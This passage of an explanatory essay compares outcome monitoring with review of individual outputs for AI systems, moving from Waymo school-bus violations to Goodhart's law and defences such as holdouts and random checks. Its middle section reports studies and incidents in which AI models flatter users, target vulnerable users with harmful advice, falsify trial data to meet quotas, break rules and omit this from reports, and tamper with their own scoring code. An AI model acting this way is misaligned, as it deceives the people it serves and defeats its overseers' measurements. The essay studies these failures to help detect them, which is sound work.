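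People found this fault through video of individual incidents, not through the crash rate. A video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus, and in October 2025 the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation. The Atlanta incident led Austin's school district to check footage from its own buses' cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the footage showed 20 violations since August, though the district's bus drivers had not reported any. The cameras record vehicles that pass a bus illegally, so the district could search a small set of relevant clips instead of footage of ordinary traffic.

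NHTSA learned of the count from a letter in which the district asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so and whether it had a software fix. Waymo declined the district's request. It had already updated the software by mid-November, and in December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

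The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes one from 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A crash rate could not have revealed the worker's answer. The investigators have not yet determined the cause, but the sequence of events suggests that a software update alone might not be enough to prevent such violations.

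In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The later incidents show that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. For example, if the fix had halved the number of violations per week, and the count covered three times as many school weeks after it as before, 60% of the violations would still have come after it. The number of taxis may also have grown, and schools may have started paying more attention to their footage.

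The early figures from Austin are consistent with a partial improvement. By late January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the total at two dozen or more incidents, with at least four since the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has had no citations since March. The absence of citations is weak evidence because citations also depend on how many buses have cameras and whether anyone checks the footage.

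### How a good total can contain a repeated fault

Both findings can be true, most simply because they count different events. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that none of the school-bus incidents under investigation involved a collision. The incidents therefore did not add to the crash total, although driving past a school bus endangers children who are crossing.

The total would barely have changed even if some violations had ended in injuries. The taxis had about 182 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, compared with about 1,023 expected at the human rate. Ten children hit beside school buses would be a scandal in any city, but ten more injury crashes would have reduced the taxis' advantage over human drivers only from 82% to 81%.

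The total also combines situations in which the software performs very differently. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes from collisions between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. An improvement that large can hide a weakness in a rare driving situation, just as a total can hide harm to a small group of users.

Waymo's cars may do better than human drivers even around school buses. The company says that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters each week, and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. But people drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo's cars do, so a comparison would need to account for how often each group met a stopped bus. Even if Waymo's cars pass stopped buses less often than people do, they could still have a fault that the company should fix.

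A fault in shared software can also recur in every car that meets the same situation, whereas one person driving past a bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same. A single report is therefore more informative about a taxi fleet than about human drivers, because it may reveal a weakness in thousands of vehicles, and one good repair can help all of them.

Education Week (2026) reports that the school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Judging that request requires knowing the risk per encounter with a bus, including near misses, which neither the crash rate nor the camera footage provides.

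### Which method found what

The table compares what each method found in the four cases.

| Case | Review of single items | Outcomes | Did they agree? | What neither measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company (He and colleagues) | AI-labelled changes merged about as often as others but drew more comments | Reverts did not rise as a share of changes | Yes, but people reviewed a smaller share of changes | Production failures, slow decline in the code, value to customers |
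| GitHub developers and app stores (Demirer and colleagues) | No ratings of single changes to compare | 30% more releases, no rise in total app use | No comparison possible | Whether the extra code was faulty or just unneeded |
| Kenyan clinics (Agweyu and colleagues) | Better diagnoses and plans in the notes, and 42 of 1,000 serious warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | No clear change in treatment failure | Compatible, but the trial was too small to confirm a modest benefit | Effects after 14 days, rare harms, loss of skills |
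| Driverless taxis (IIHS, Waymo, NTSB) | Repeated illegal passing of school buses, and a remote worker's wrong answer | About 80% fewer injury crashes per mile | No conflict, because they counted different events | Violations and near misses per encounter with a bus |

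## When AI systems optimise the outcome metric

When the software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests, it gave them a reason to pad the count, so He and colleagues had to check whether the extra requests were real work. The same doubt arises when an AI system, or the company that develops it, tries to improve the metric others use to judge its results. A metric that has tracked customers' problems well for years can stop tracking them once someone optimises it.

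This can happen in four main ways. In order of the ability they require of the AI system, they are:

1. Developers use the metric to train a model or to choose between versions. The model doesn't need to know that the metric exists.
2. The model learns which users reward harmful replies, so the average improves while a minority suffers.
3. An agent receives a target and breaks rules to reach it.
4. The AI system alters the measurement itself.

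### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

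A simple model makes the law more precise. Suppose a company counts the tickets that its support assistant closes (M) because it wants to know how many problems the assistant solves (V). The gap between them, E = M − V, differs from one version of the assistant to another. If V and E are independent and follow a normal distribution, a version that scores m points above average on the metric will on average be better at solving problems by

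m · σ²ᵥ / (σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ)

points, where σ²ᵥ and σ²ₑ are the variances of V and E. If the two vary equally, half of the measured advantage is real. A company that picks the version with the highest score then gets less than the metric promises, but it still gets an improvement.

Optimising an outcome metric too far can also harm the true goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the result depends on how often very large gaps occur between the metric and the goal. Over-optimising is useless for the goal under what they call the weak law, and harmful under the strong law. The strong law is more likely to apply when the distribution of gaps has a long tail.

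An invented example shows how rare, large gaps cause trouble. V and E each have a standard deviation of one percentage point. In addition, one version in 200 has a closure rate 20 points above average because it tells customers that their problem is solved, but the share of problems it solves is 5 points below average. The company tests multiple versions and releases the one that closes the most tickets.

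| Versions tested | Chance that at least one games the metric | Average measured gain | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 39% | 10.0 points | −0.9 points |
| 1,000 | 99% | 19.9 points | −5.0 points |

As the company tests more versions, its metric improves but its customers fare worse. Measuring the winning version again would not reveal the problem, because it would close just as many tickets.

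*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four mechanisms behind the law:

- In regressional Goodhart, the metric and the goal differ somewhat, so the best score partly reflects a favourable gap. The formula above describes this case.
- In extremal Goodhart, the relationship holds only within the usual range. Cutting a support chat from 11 minutes to two may mean better service, but cutting it to ten seconds probably doesn't.
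- In causal Goodhart, the metric and the goal go together without the metric causing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.
- In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the metric.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) says its results probably do not capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure. In more recent experiments, AI agents have manipulated the measures used to score them.

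### A reward for flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies contributed to the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on these ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

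Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, and the results looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the favourable test results, despite the experts' impressions.

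The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check because it relied partly on the same ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs-ups by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement. The experts had an advantage because they didn't need to decide in advance what to count. However, OpenAI gives no figures for the test and doesn't say how often experts had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. The case shows that people can notice problems that totals miss, but not how reliable their impressions are.

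Keeping the ratings out of training might not have been enough, because OpenAI also used them to decide whether to release the model. A company can select a bad version by choosing the one that scores best, as in the example of the support assistant. OpenAI now says it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even if the A/B test looks good.

### A better average and a harmed minority

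People notice a flattering model because it affects nearly everyone who uses it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when only a few users reward harmful replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model. In each round, the Llama model talked with simulated users, another AI model rated its replies as those users might, and the researchers trained the Llama model to produce more of the well-rated ones. The 128,000 starting prompts covered therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics.

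When all users gave exploitable feedback, the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the therapy-like conversations, it encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. In the booking task, it told customers that a failed booking had gone through, and they could not see for themselves that it hadn't.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable, giving them profiles that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Other users' profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the profiles didn't say anyone was gullible. This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

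Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up to 60% of replies under both versions. Among the other 2%, the share rises from 60% to 95% once the chatbot starts encouraging their drug use. In a service with a million users, the overall share would rise from 60% to 60.7% while 20,000 people received dangerous advice. Splitting the ratings by subgroup can reveal a harm that the average hides, but here it would make the results look even better, because the harmed group gives the highest ratings. The company would need a different measure, such as whether these users were still taking drugs a month later.

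Random review would do better if reviewers sampled only therapy-like conversations. If 2% of these are harmful and reviewers recognise every case, reading 150 gives a 95% chance of finding one. If therapy-like conversations make up only 1% of all conversations with the chatbot, and reviewers sample from all of them, they need to read 15,000 for the same chance. Reading the model's written reasoning might not help much, because Williams and colleagues found that it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

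The study's main weakness is that it used no real users. Its models were also small by current standards. Williams and colleagues point to a user study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which found similar effects when models learned from paid annotators. Targeting should be harder with annotators, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

Later evidence from real products supports parts of the result. Sharma and colleagues' data on Claude showed that some real users reward potentially harmful replies, and the GPT-4o update suggests that training on such feedback can change a widely used model. Neither shows that a deployed model has learned to single out vulnerable people.

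### Agents that break rules to meet a target

A company can also create the problem after training by giving an agent a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 40 simulated workplaces. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model, MiniMax M2.7, decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' lab results were data-entry errors and replaced them with values that met the criteria.

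Anyone who counted eligible patients would then have seen the agent meet its quota, and a reviewer who checked one invitation against the altered database would have found nothing wrong. But the trial would have enrolled patients who didn't meet its medical criteria.

Each scenario has two versions. In one, the user orders the agent to make sure it reaches the target. In the other, the user only mentions the target and why it matters. Four AI models judged each run on a scale from 0 to 5, and Li and colleagues counted a run as a violation if the median score was at least 3, the score for intentional misconduct. The table shows the share of runs that were violations for five of the 12 models in the current version of the benchmark.

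| Model | All runs | Target only mentioned | Target ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Softer wording made little difference overall. In the scenarios that models completed in both versions, they broke the rules 34% of the time when the user ordered the result and 29% of the time when the user only mentioned it.

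Newer models were not consistently better. The rate fell in five of nine model families and rose in four, but only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% (version 5.1) to 21.2% (version 5.5), and Grok's from 40.0% to 62.8%. An organisation therefore can't assume that a newer model will follow the rules as well as the one it replaces.

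When Li and colleagues asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards, the models rated 247 of their 298 violations (83%) as unethical. This is encouraging for per-item review, because a program that reads the full record of an agent's actions may catch misconduct that the target figure doesn't show. The reviewer needs that record as well as the finished report.

Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and caution against using it to estimate how often agents misbehave in real deployments. Nearly half of the scenarios concern healthcare, and no human verified the AI judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 had no recorded failures, but its true failure rate in such scenarios could still be as high as about 9%. Small changes in context also had large effects. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal,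 although the two tasks were technically almost the same.

A target can be an instruction to finish the job rather than a number. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such an instruction on 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that still lacked an approval. The user was away and the agent could not ask anyone else, so the only correct response was to stop and report the problem. In half of the runs, the software instructed the agent to keep going until the task was done and prompted it to continue when it stopped early. The table shows how often, on average, 12 open models broke the rule.

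| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. In a sample of runs that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. The final reports often did not mention the violation.

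On these tasks, a company that ranked models by how many jobs they finished would favour the ones that broke rules, because a model could fully complete a job only by breaking a rule. The choice of model affected rule-breaking more than the pressure to finish did. When the rule was in a document and the models were under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

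Lee and colleagues made a goal conflict with a rule in every such task, so their figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. If the two conflict in 1% of tasks and agents then break the rule 43.6% of the time, they would break it in about 0.4% of all tasks. A service that handles 1.3 million tasks a month would have about 5,700 violations a month, and a monitor that counts completed tasks would record them all as successes.

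### Altering the measurement

The agent that rewrote patients' lab results changed the data behind its own quota, which researchers call measurement tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines this as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result instead of achieving it. If a system altered only one measurement, the others could still expose the problem.

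Roger and colleagues tested whether a program could tell real successes from fake ones without anyone labelling the fakes. They built four datasets, each with a trusted part and an untrusted part. In the trusted part, the measurements always match what happened, as they might in tasks simple enough for people to follow every step. In the untrusted part, some examples have measurements that all indicate success even though the outcome was bad.

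One of the four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault, and three sensors then report whether it is still there. In half of the untrusted training examples, all three sensors indicate that the diamond is there, but in a fifth of those it is gone. The detector must score real successes higher than fake ones. The researchers' techniques beat simple methods on most of the datasets but fell short of a detector trained on the true answers. The researchers constructed the fakes themselves, so this early work didn't test whether AI systems would tamper on their own.

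In *RewardHackingAgents*, a more recent study, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve a machine-learning model and gave them access to the files used to train and score it. In about half of the runs, the agent tried to change the code that computed or reported its score, without being told to. These attempts no longer had any effect when a trusted copy of the scoring code, stored outside the agent's reach, determined the result.

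The experiment used small open models, including TinyLlama, so tampering may require less ability than expected when the scoring code is easy to access. The figure of one half may overstate deliberate tampering, because any edit to the scoring procedure counted as an attempt, including one that may have been a mistake. The share was 0.5 for both models, and two agent designs each supplied half of the runs, so one design could account for most of the attempts.

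Tampering can do more damage when an agent improves its own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that such agents keep their changes and build on them in later rounds, so faults can accumulate. If each round has a 2% chance of adding a lasting fault to the way the agent measures its progress, the chance of at least one such fault after 50 rounds is 64%. After such a fault, the agent may choose changes because they score well on a faulty measure.

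AI agents' interest in how they are scored can also lead to harm outside a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, they seemed to do so mainly to understand how an evaluation scored them.

### When measured results improve and real ones decline

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how such problems could spread through society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. But someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't rely on trial and error, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Christiano argues that machine learning, which is powerful at trial and error, will make measurable goals much easier to reach but help less with goals that are hard to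 measure.

Companies and governments would therefore give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as reported crime instead of safety. At first this works well, and people correct the stand-ins when they go wrong. But as the systems become more complex, people can no longer make those corrections without help from AI that is also pursuing something measurable. People gradually lose much of their influence over where society is going, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

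Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why people wouldn't simply stop. He suggests five reasons:

- A company or government that gives up the AI system loses out to rivals that keep it.
- People who profit from the system lobby against limits on it.
- It is genuinely unclear whether things are getting worse.
- Society comes to depend on the system, and people lose the skills to replace it.
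- The AI systems themselves resist changes that would lower their scores.

This lack of clarity matters most for outcome monitoring. People who think things are going well can point to rising figures for health, income and life satisfaction, because those are the figures the AI systems optimise, while critics may have only a vague sense that something is wrong.

Clarke's example of an AI police service shows how this could begin. The service has to minimise the number of complaints it receives by the end of the day, so it gives better protection to people who don't complain. Suppose the number of people with a reason to complain rises from 1,000 to 1,200, but the share who do so falls from 50% to 30%. Complaints then fall by 28%, from 500 to 360, even though 20% more people have a reason to complain.

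US police departments have had similar trouble with CompStat, a system they use to track crime and hold officers to account. According to Clarke, New York's reported crime was down 80% one year, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. His source is a podcast, so the figures are rough. If they are roughly right, a distorted metric can exaggerate an improvement without hiding a decline. Clarke gives academic publishing as a milder case, in which pressure to publish does some harm but may do more good.

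In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agrees with much of it but questions some of its reasoning. Clarke thinks people may have more trouble catching an AI system that interferes with measurements, because its workings are hard to understand. Shah replies that AI systems are easier to inspect than human minds, so replacing individual people with them shouldn't make much difference. Clarke accepts this but doubts that an institution made up of AI systems would stay as easy to understand as today's institutions. Shah also considers dependence on AI and resistance by AI more important than the other three reasons.

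The experiments and the GPT-4o case support the first part of Christiano's argument by showing that measured results can improve while real ones get worse. They give much less support to the idea that people couldn't reverse the change. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days and could go back to the old model. Recovery would be much harder if people couldn't recognise the harm themselves, or if they had lost the means to do the work without AI. Clarke calls his own historical comparisons far from decisive, and the scenario assumes that developers still can't reliably make AI systems pursue what people intend.

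### Ways to protect the metric

An organisation can protect its outcome data in several ways, but each leaves some problems unsolved.

| Defence | Training or selection on the metric | Harm to a minority | Agent breaks rules for a target | Altered measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a metric out of training and out of the choice between versions | Protects that metric | Helps only if the metric captures the harm | Little help if the agent knows the target | No help |
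| Store records where the AI system can't change them | No help | No help unless they record the later harm | Helps if they show what the agent did | Protects those records |
| Require several measures that are hard to satisfy together | Helps | Helps only if one of them captures the harm | Helps if one of them covers the rules | Fails if the system can alter all of them |
| Check random cases without notice | Reveals the gap | Reveals it if the sample is large enough | Reveals it if checkers can see the actions | Reveals it |

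A company can train a model on some metrics and keep another for checking the result. If OpenAI had judged its update by a metric it hadn't used in training, such as how users felt about the advice a week later, flattery would have been less likely to be mistaken for an improvement. But the reserved metric loses its value if the company always releases the version that scores best on it.

Using the reserved metric only to reject bad versions is safer than using it to pick the best one. In the support assistant example, one version in 200 games the metric. If the company rejects the lowest-scoring tenth of versions and picks at random from the rest, the chance of releasing one that games the metric rises only from 0.50% to 0.56%. If it instead picks the highest-scoring of 100 versions, the chance is 39%.

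A test can also become a target when developers adjust a model until it passes. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data to prevent manipulation, which improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. If it trains models specifically to pass them, scores could likewise improve with little reduction in sycophancy.

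Independent records protect against tampering, as Atinafu and Cohen showed by moving the scoring code out of the agents' reach. This increased the median running time in their runs by about 25–31% and protected only the scoring. In a separate test with scripted attacks, a program could still cheat by reading the test answers during training, which the researchers had to block separately. In the clinical-trial scenario, the laboratory's own copy of the results would have exposed the 25 altered records.

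Crime statistics offer a precedent. Kelling (1999), in *Measuring What Matters*, notes that surveys of victims supplement police data because they include crimes people may never have reported. A police department can make its figures look better by recording fewer crimes, but that doesn't change what victims report in surveys. Researchers can sometimes find signs of manipulation in the official figures too. Eckhouse uses the fact that US police departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning they conclude it didn't happen, but can't do the same with other violent crimes. An unusual pattern in rape cases alone can therefore be a sign of manipulation.

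Secure records don't help when the data are accurate but measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's users did like the flattering model, so storing their ratings more securely would have made no difference. A holdout doesn't solve this either if the company compares the two groups on the same misleading metric.

Using several measures works best when cheating on one makes another worse. An assistant that closes tickets without solving the problem will probably cause more repeat inquiries. The company should set a minimum standard for each measure instead of combining them into one score. If closed tickets improve by 10 points and repeat inquiries get worse by 4, an equally weighted average shows a gain of 3 points, but a separate standard for repeat inquiries would stop the release. Something similar happened with the GPT-4o update, when new reward signals weakened the influence of the one that had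 restrained flattery.

Training can also produce behaviour that satisfies every measure and is still harmful. In one experiment, Williams and colleagues used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, so that replies had to please the user and pass the filter. In the booking task, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage customers from booking at all, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

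In an unannounced field check, people choose some finished cases at random and find out what happened, such as by confirming with the bank that a refund arrived. If a fifth of reported successes are fake, as in the vault example, 14 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If 1% are fake, the same chance requires about 300 checks.

Checks should cover ordinary work, because agents may behave differently in a special test. The large difference between journal submissions and grant renewals in Li and colleagues' benchmark shows that a small change in context can matter a lot. Choosing cases only after the work is finished also prevents staff or AI systems from preparing for the check.

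Field checks require an outcome that someone can verify. A checker can find out within minutes whether a refund arrived or an invoice was approved. But it may be unclear for years whether an AI system gave Bob good advice about his vote, and Bob may never know.

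## Using the two methods together

Outcome totals can show that an AI system is doing harm, and reading individual outputs can show how it does so. An organisation can combine the two methods in a loop. It compares the system's outcomes with those of a control group and uses any unusual total to decide which outputs people should read. It then runs an experiment to test what they find before it repairs or withdraws the system.

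### From an alarm to a repair

The support assistant handles 1.3 million requests a month, 2% of which normally end badly. Before releasing a new version, the company decides which outcomes count as bad, how large a rise triggers an alarm, and who can stop the release. If it waits until the results arrive, staff can pick the measure that makes the release look good. The company also records the topic of each request and the version that answered it, and keeps at least one outcome measure out of training.

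In the last stage of a staged release, the company randomly assigns half of the requests to each version. After a month, 13,000 requests have ended badly with the old version and 13,650 with the new one. The difference is about four standard errors, which is enough to raise an alarm.

Reviewers who recognise a fifth of faulty replies would have to read randomly chosen replies for about 500 hours to have a 95% chance of catching one of the 650 extra cases. The company instead breaks the totals down by topic and finds that the whole excess comes from refund requests, where bad outcomes doubled from 650 to 1,300. About half of the new version's bad refund cases must therefore come from the fault, so reviewers can get the same 95% chance by reading about 30 of them, which takes an hour.

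Reviewers who know that a case ended badly may find fault with a good reply. The company can guard against this by mixing in refund cases that ended badly under the old version and hiding which version wrote each reply.

Suppose the reviewers notice that the new version counts the 30-day return period from the order date instead of the delivery date. This is a plausible cause of the excess bad outcomes, but the new version may also handle refunds badly in other ways. The company corrects the deadline and randomly assigns half of the new version's refund requests to the corrected version. In a week, each group gets about 3,750 requests. If the wrong deadline causes the whole excess, about 150 requests should end badly in the uncorrected group and 75 in the corrected group, a difference of about five standard errors. If the correction removes only half of the excess, the new version has another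 fault, and the reviewers go back to the cases to find it.

The experiment exposes about 75 more customers to a known fault. That may be acceptable if the fault results in a small fee that the company can refund. If the fault could cost people their savings, the company should withdraw the new version first and then compare the corrected version with the old one.

Once the company knows the cause, it can also help people it could not identify from the totals. It can search every reply for the wrong deadline, contact the customers who received it, and add a check for the error to its release tests.

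The loop can also start with individual reports. Dai and colleagues describe how a hospital system could collect clinicians' reports about an AI tool that writes up appointments, along with the corrections they made. If it finds from these reports that the tool often makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, it can warn its clinicians and tell the developer.

### Keeping some of the review random

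An alarm can direct reviewers only to harms that appear in the outcome data, and a risk ranking can direct them only to outputs that look risky. Both may miss a fault in ordinary-looking, low-stakes replies, so the company needs to reserve part of its review for outputs chosen at random.

The US tax authority, the IRS, divides its audits in a similar way. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), it audits random samples from different groups of taxpayers to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and selects other taxpayers by risk to recover money. Using masked IRS audit data, the paper found that a single system combining both kinds of audit could collect revenue more efficiently and still estimate total unpaid tax accurately. It also found that methods favouring cases with a high possible payoff led to more audits of high earners without bringing in more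 money.

To decide how much random review it needs, a company can estimate how many people a fault will harm before reviewers catch it. If reviewers read a random share r of outputs and recognise a harmful one with probability s, they catch each harmful output with probability rs. On average, the fault produces 1/(rs) harmful outputs, up to and including the first one they catch. If r is 1% and s is 20%, that is 500 outputs, whether the fault is common or rare, though a rare fault takes longer to produce them.

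The company can weigh this harm against the cost of reading. Let N be the number of outputs a month, c the cost of reading one, d the damage from one harmful output, and F the number of new faults a month. The total monthly cost, rNc + Fd/(rs), is lowest when

r = √(Fd / (sNc))

Suppose one new fault appears each month, each faulty reply costs a customer €2, and reading a reply costs the company €1. With 1.3 million requests a month and reviewers who recognise a fifth of faulty replies, the best share of replies to read is about 0.28%, or 3,600 a month. If each faulty reply cost €200, the best share would be ten times as large.

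Reading conversations is worthwhile here even though each review costs more than the expected harm in that conversation, because catching a fault once can protect all later customers. The formula assumes that one catch is enough to identify and repair the fault immediately. It also leaves out outcome monitoring, which will often find a fault sooner if the harm appears in the data.

### Correcting an automated grader's count

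An automated grader, usually another AI model, can judge every output, but its count of faulty ones is wrong in two ways. It misses some faults and flags some good replies. If people have checked a sample of its verdicts, the company can correct the count with

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of faulty replies that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of good replies that it leaves unflagged. The observed rate is the share of all replies that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the formula comes from writing the observed rate as the sum of correct and false flags, then solving for the true rate of faulty replies. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

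Suppose the grader flags 3% of replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate of faulty replies is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. Among 100,000 replies, about 1,282 are faulty, and the grader flags 1,026 of them. It also flags 2% of the 98,718 good replies, which is 1,974. About two-thirds of its 3,000 flags are therefore wrong.

When faults are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. If the company measured the 98% on 1,000 good replies, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, and the true fault rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.4%. Measuring sensitivity also takes a lot of reviewing, because the missed faults are among the unflagged replies, and in this example reviewers would find fewer than three in 1,000 of those replies.

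The correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, meaning the grader can barely tell good outputs from bad. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. With Mistral Large as the grader, the denominators were 0.40 and 0.52 for the two models' maths answers, and 0.09 and 0.38 for their biology answers.

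Reviewers should check a new random sample for each model or version a grader assesses, because the grader's accuracy can change. Fiedler measured accuracy once and used the result for every model, and one corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The same could happen between two versions of the support assistant. Suppose the new version's mistakes sound more convincing, so the grader catches only 40% of them, and the true rate of faulty replies rises from 1.3% to 2.0%. The grader would flag 2.76% of replies instead of 3%. If the company corrected this figure with the old sensitivity of 80%, it would estimate the new version's rate at 1.0% and think that the assistant had improved.

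Researchers can't always meet this condition. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Its classifier had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, but the specificity estimate came from only 94 pairs. The sample also included no pairs of human reviews, so the study had to assume that the classifier was equally accurate on such pairs.

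### When the grader misses the same faults

The formula can't recover a true rate from a grader that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's AI agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check flagged none of the 100 generated test conversations, while human review confirmed 23 defects across them. With an observed rate of zero and a specificity of 98%, the formula gives a true rate of −2.6%, which is impossible.

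The AI grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, used the brand's voice and personalised the service. Of 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart, 113 ended up under brand voice. The check that could block a release did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

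The grader did best on faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and worst on faults that show only across several messages. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway. To catch the problem, the grader would have had to check the cart against the allergy mentioned earlier. The evidence comes from one product, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But any company can check whether the faults it cares about have a category in its grader and whether anyone acts on the scores.

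Better categories don't help if the grader makes the same mistake as the system it grades, which is more likely when both use the same underlying model. Suppose both wrongly count the return period from the order date, and this error now appears in 3% of replies, in addition to the 1.3% with other faults. The grader flags none of the new errors, so the observed rate falls from 3% to 2.94%. The corrected rate falls from 1.3% to 1.2%, while the true rate has more than tripled to 4.3%.

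Human reviewers would find the problem in a new random sample if they know the rule. If another AI model checks the sample, it may share the error. Outcome data provide a more independent check, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may complain even if the grader marked the refusal as correct.

### Prediction-powered inference

A more general way to combine human and automated judgements is prediction-powered inference. It starts from what people find in a random sample and uses the grader's verdicts on all outputs to make that estimate more precise. In the version that Fiedler tested, called PPI++, the estimate is

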